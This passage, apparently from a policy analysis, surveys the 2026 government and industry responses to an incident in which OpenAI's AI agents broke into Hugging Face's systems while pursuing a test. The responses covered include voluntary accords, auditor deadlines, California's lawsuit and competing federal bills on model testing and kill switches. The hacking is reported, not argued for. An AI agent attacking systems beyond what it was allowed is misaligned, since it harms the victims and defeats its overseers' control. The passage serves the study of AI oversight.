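The same day, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. According to Duball, the companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking. They also agreed to outside evaluation and to have an independent committee of each company's board review its progress.

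The White House announced no means of enforcing any of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

### A licence in all but name

The June order may have become stricter in practice than on paper. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's arrangements as a de facto licensing system for AI models. A company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a government that is also a large customer and could make business difficult for it in other ways.

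If Conner is right, the government has something close to the power to refuse a model, the power that mattered most in the comparison of impact assessments and audits. But in mid-October the administration had still not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it banned companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a ban would be a serious problem for Britain, whose institute has no legal right to an American company's model.

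The federal centre that tests AI models, a division of the Commerce Department that is supposed to be independent, also came under pressure. In November the Associated Press reported that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)). Reporting to the White House brings the testers closer to officials who want American AI to succeed, though it doesn't make the centre's results wrong. The National Institutes of Health was in a somewhat similar position when it both promoted recombinant DNA research and wrote its safety rules.

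### California goes to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. At the start of October he subpoenaed the company for more details about the security of its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, which also mentions reports of a federal investigation into OpenAI and other developers. About ten weeks after the incident, the subpoena gave an outside body a legal right to information about it.

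California sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) also describes the case as being about missing safeguards. Private lawyers had already filed a class action, arguing that OpenAI could not escape liability by saying its agents had acted by themselves.

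The state's lawsuit has come closer to binding, independent oversight than any other response to the break-in. It could lead to a court order or a settlement that requires changes, as Detroit's settlement did. But neither has happened yet, and Detroit's settlement came four years after the wrongful arrest became public.

### Auditors by the end of the year

The September accord set no deadlines. On 3 December the six companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a task force announced by Trump in October and chaired by the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim"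 to convene an independent board committee.

These commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Each company hires its own auditor, as employers do under New York City's hiring law. Even an honest auditor may see only what its contract allows. It would help if auditors could publish their findings, or had to send them to the government, without the company's permission.

### Three stronger bills

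*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that Congress had by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The bills differ mainly in who does the testing. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Such a rule could have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before each release but leave the testing to independent verification organisations. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also leave testing to such organisations. It sets no binding federal safety standards and no longer has Obernolte's formal support. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom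 supported the original FRONTIER Act, argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that competing verifiers could keep up with AI better than fixed rules. Verifiers could also compete to be lenient, unless the regulator chose them or punished them for missing a danger.

SAFE is the strongest of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties, but it is still a discussion draft. It would let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of research. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately after the bill passed, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028, 26 months after the break-in. A developer that releases a new model every two months would release nine more during the 18-month wait.

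Democrats will control Congress from January, which may help these bills. But Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

| Measure | Binding? | Independent? | In force in early December? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK model testing | No | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 | Yes | Partly; the state relies on companies' reports | Yes |
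| RAISE Act | Yes | Partly, for the same reason | No, from January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Not on developers | Yes, but one official sets and applies the standard | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Would be | Yes | No |
| September Senate draft | Would be | Yes | No |
| Six-company accord | No | Partly; companies hire the auditors | Yes, but auditors are not due until 31 December |
| California's lawsuit | Only after a judgment or settlement | Yes | Pending |
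| SAFE AI Act | Would be | Yes, government evaluators | No |
| MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Would be | Yes, if verifiers don't depend on developers | No |

### The case for voluntary measures

Voluntary measures have the clear advantage of already being in place. The June order and the September accord each came within about three months of the event that prompted them, while Congress passed nothing. Companies can also change a voluntary standard quickly when it turns out to be wrong. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, told reporters that AI had already made an earlier House report's proposals "obsolete". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", and it may lead to something firmer.

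The companies also know far more about their models than any official does. Trump said models are so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to examine. But Hugging Face detected the July intrusion without access to OpenAI's models, and METR worked out a good deal of what had happened within weeks.

Voluntary measures have had some success in the past. American utilities followed voluntary rules for almost four decades, and the stock exchanges' voluntary reviews improved their computers. Both arrangements worked worst when a precaution was burdensome and mostly protected other people. A security check that delays a model's release and protects a company like Hugging Face is that kind of precaution. If outsiders can read the auditors' first reports, they should be able to see whether the signatories accept delays they don't like.

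### How the predictions have done so far

Small failures came first, as the hopeful view expects. The June breach in Australia and most of the cases OpenAI later published preceded the attack on Hugging Face. But outsiders mostly didn't notice them in time, and the weakest premise of the hopeful view was that they would. It is too early to say whether binding oversight will follow within a year or two.

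Nate Soares expected much attention but weak or misdirected measures. An order to rename AI, signed the same week that Senate talks stalled, closely fits his prediction. California's lawsuit does not, nor do three bills that would let the government block a model. If one of those bills became law over the industry's objections, his prediction would be wrong in an important respect.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument has had mixed success this year. OpenAI asked for a stricter law, which suggests wide agreement that the break-in was serious, but people still disagree about what it showed. The coalition that wrote to the Senate saw the summer's incidents as evidence of a plausible threat to humanity's existence, while OpenAI treated the break-in as a computer security problem in its proposed amendment.

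Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor can point out that ordinary defences worked, since Hugging Face stopped the attack by itself. They also expected pressure for emergency controls to grow where governments had neglected such defences, and the kill switch bills are an example of that pressure. However, the intruders were after a test, and an attacker trying to do maximum damage would have put more strain on those defences.

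Events in 2026 also support the view of Stephen Casper and colleagues that governments need rules to get evidence. California's reporting duty did not apply, so the state depended on OpenAI's own disclosure, and Australia did not learn of a breach of its own portal for about three months. There is no comparison case in which a company had to report an incident and did.
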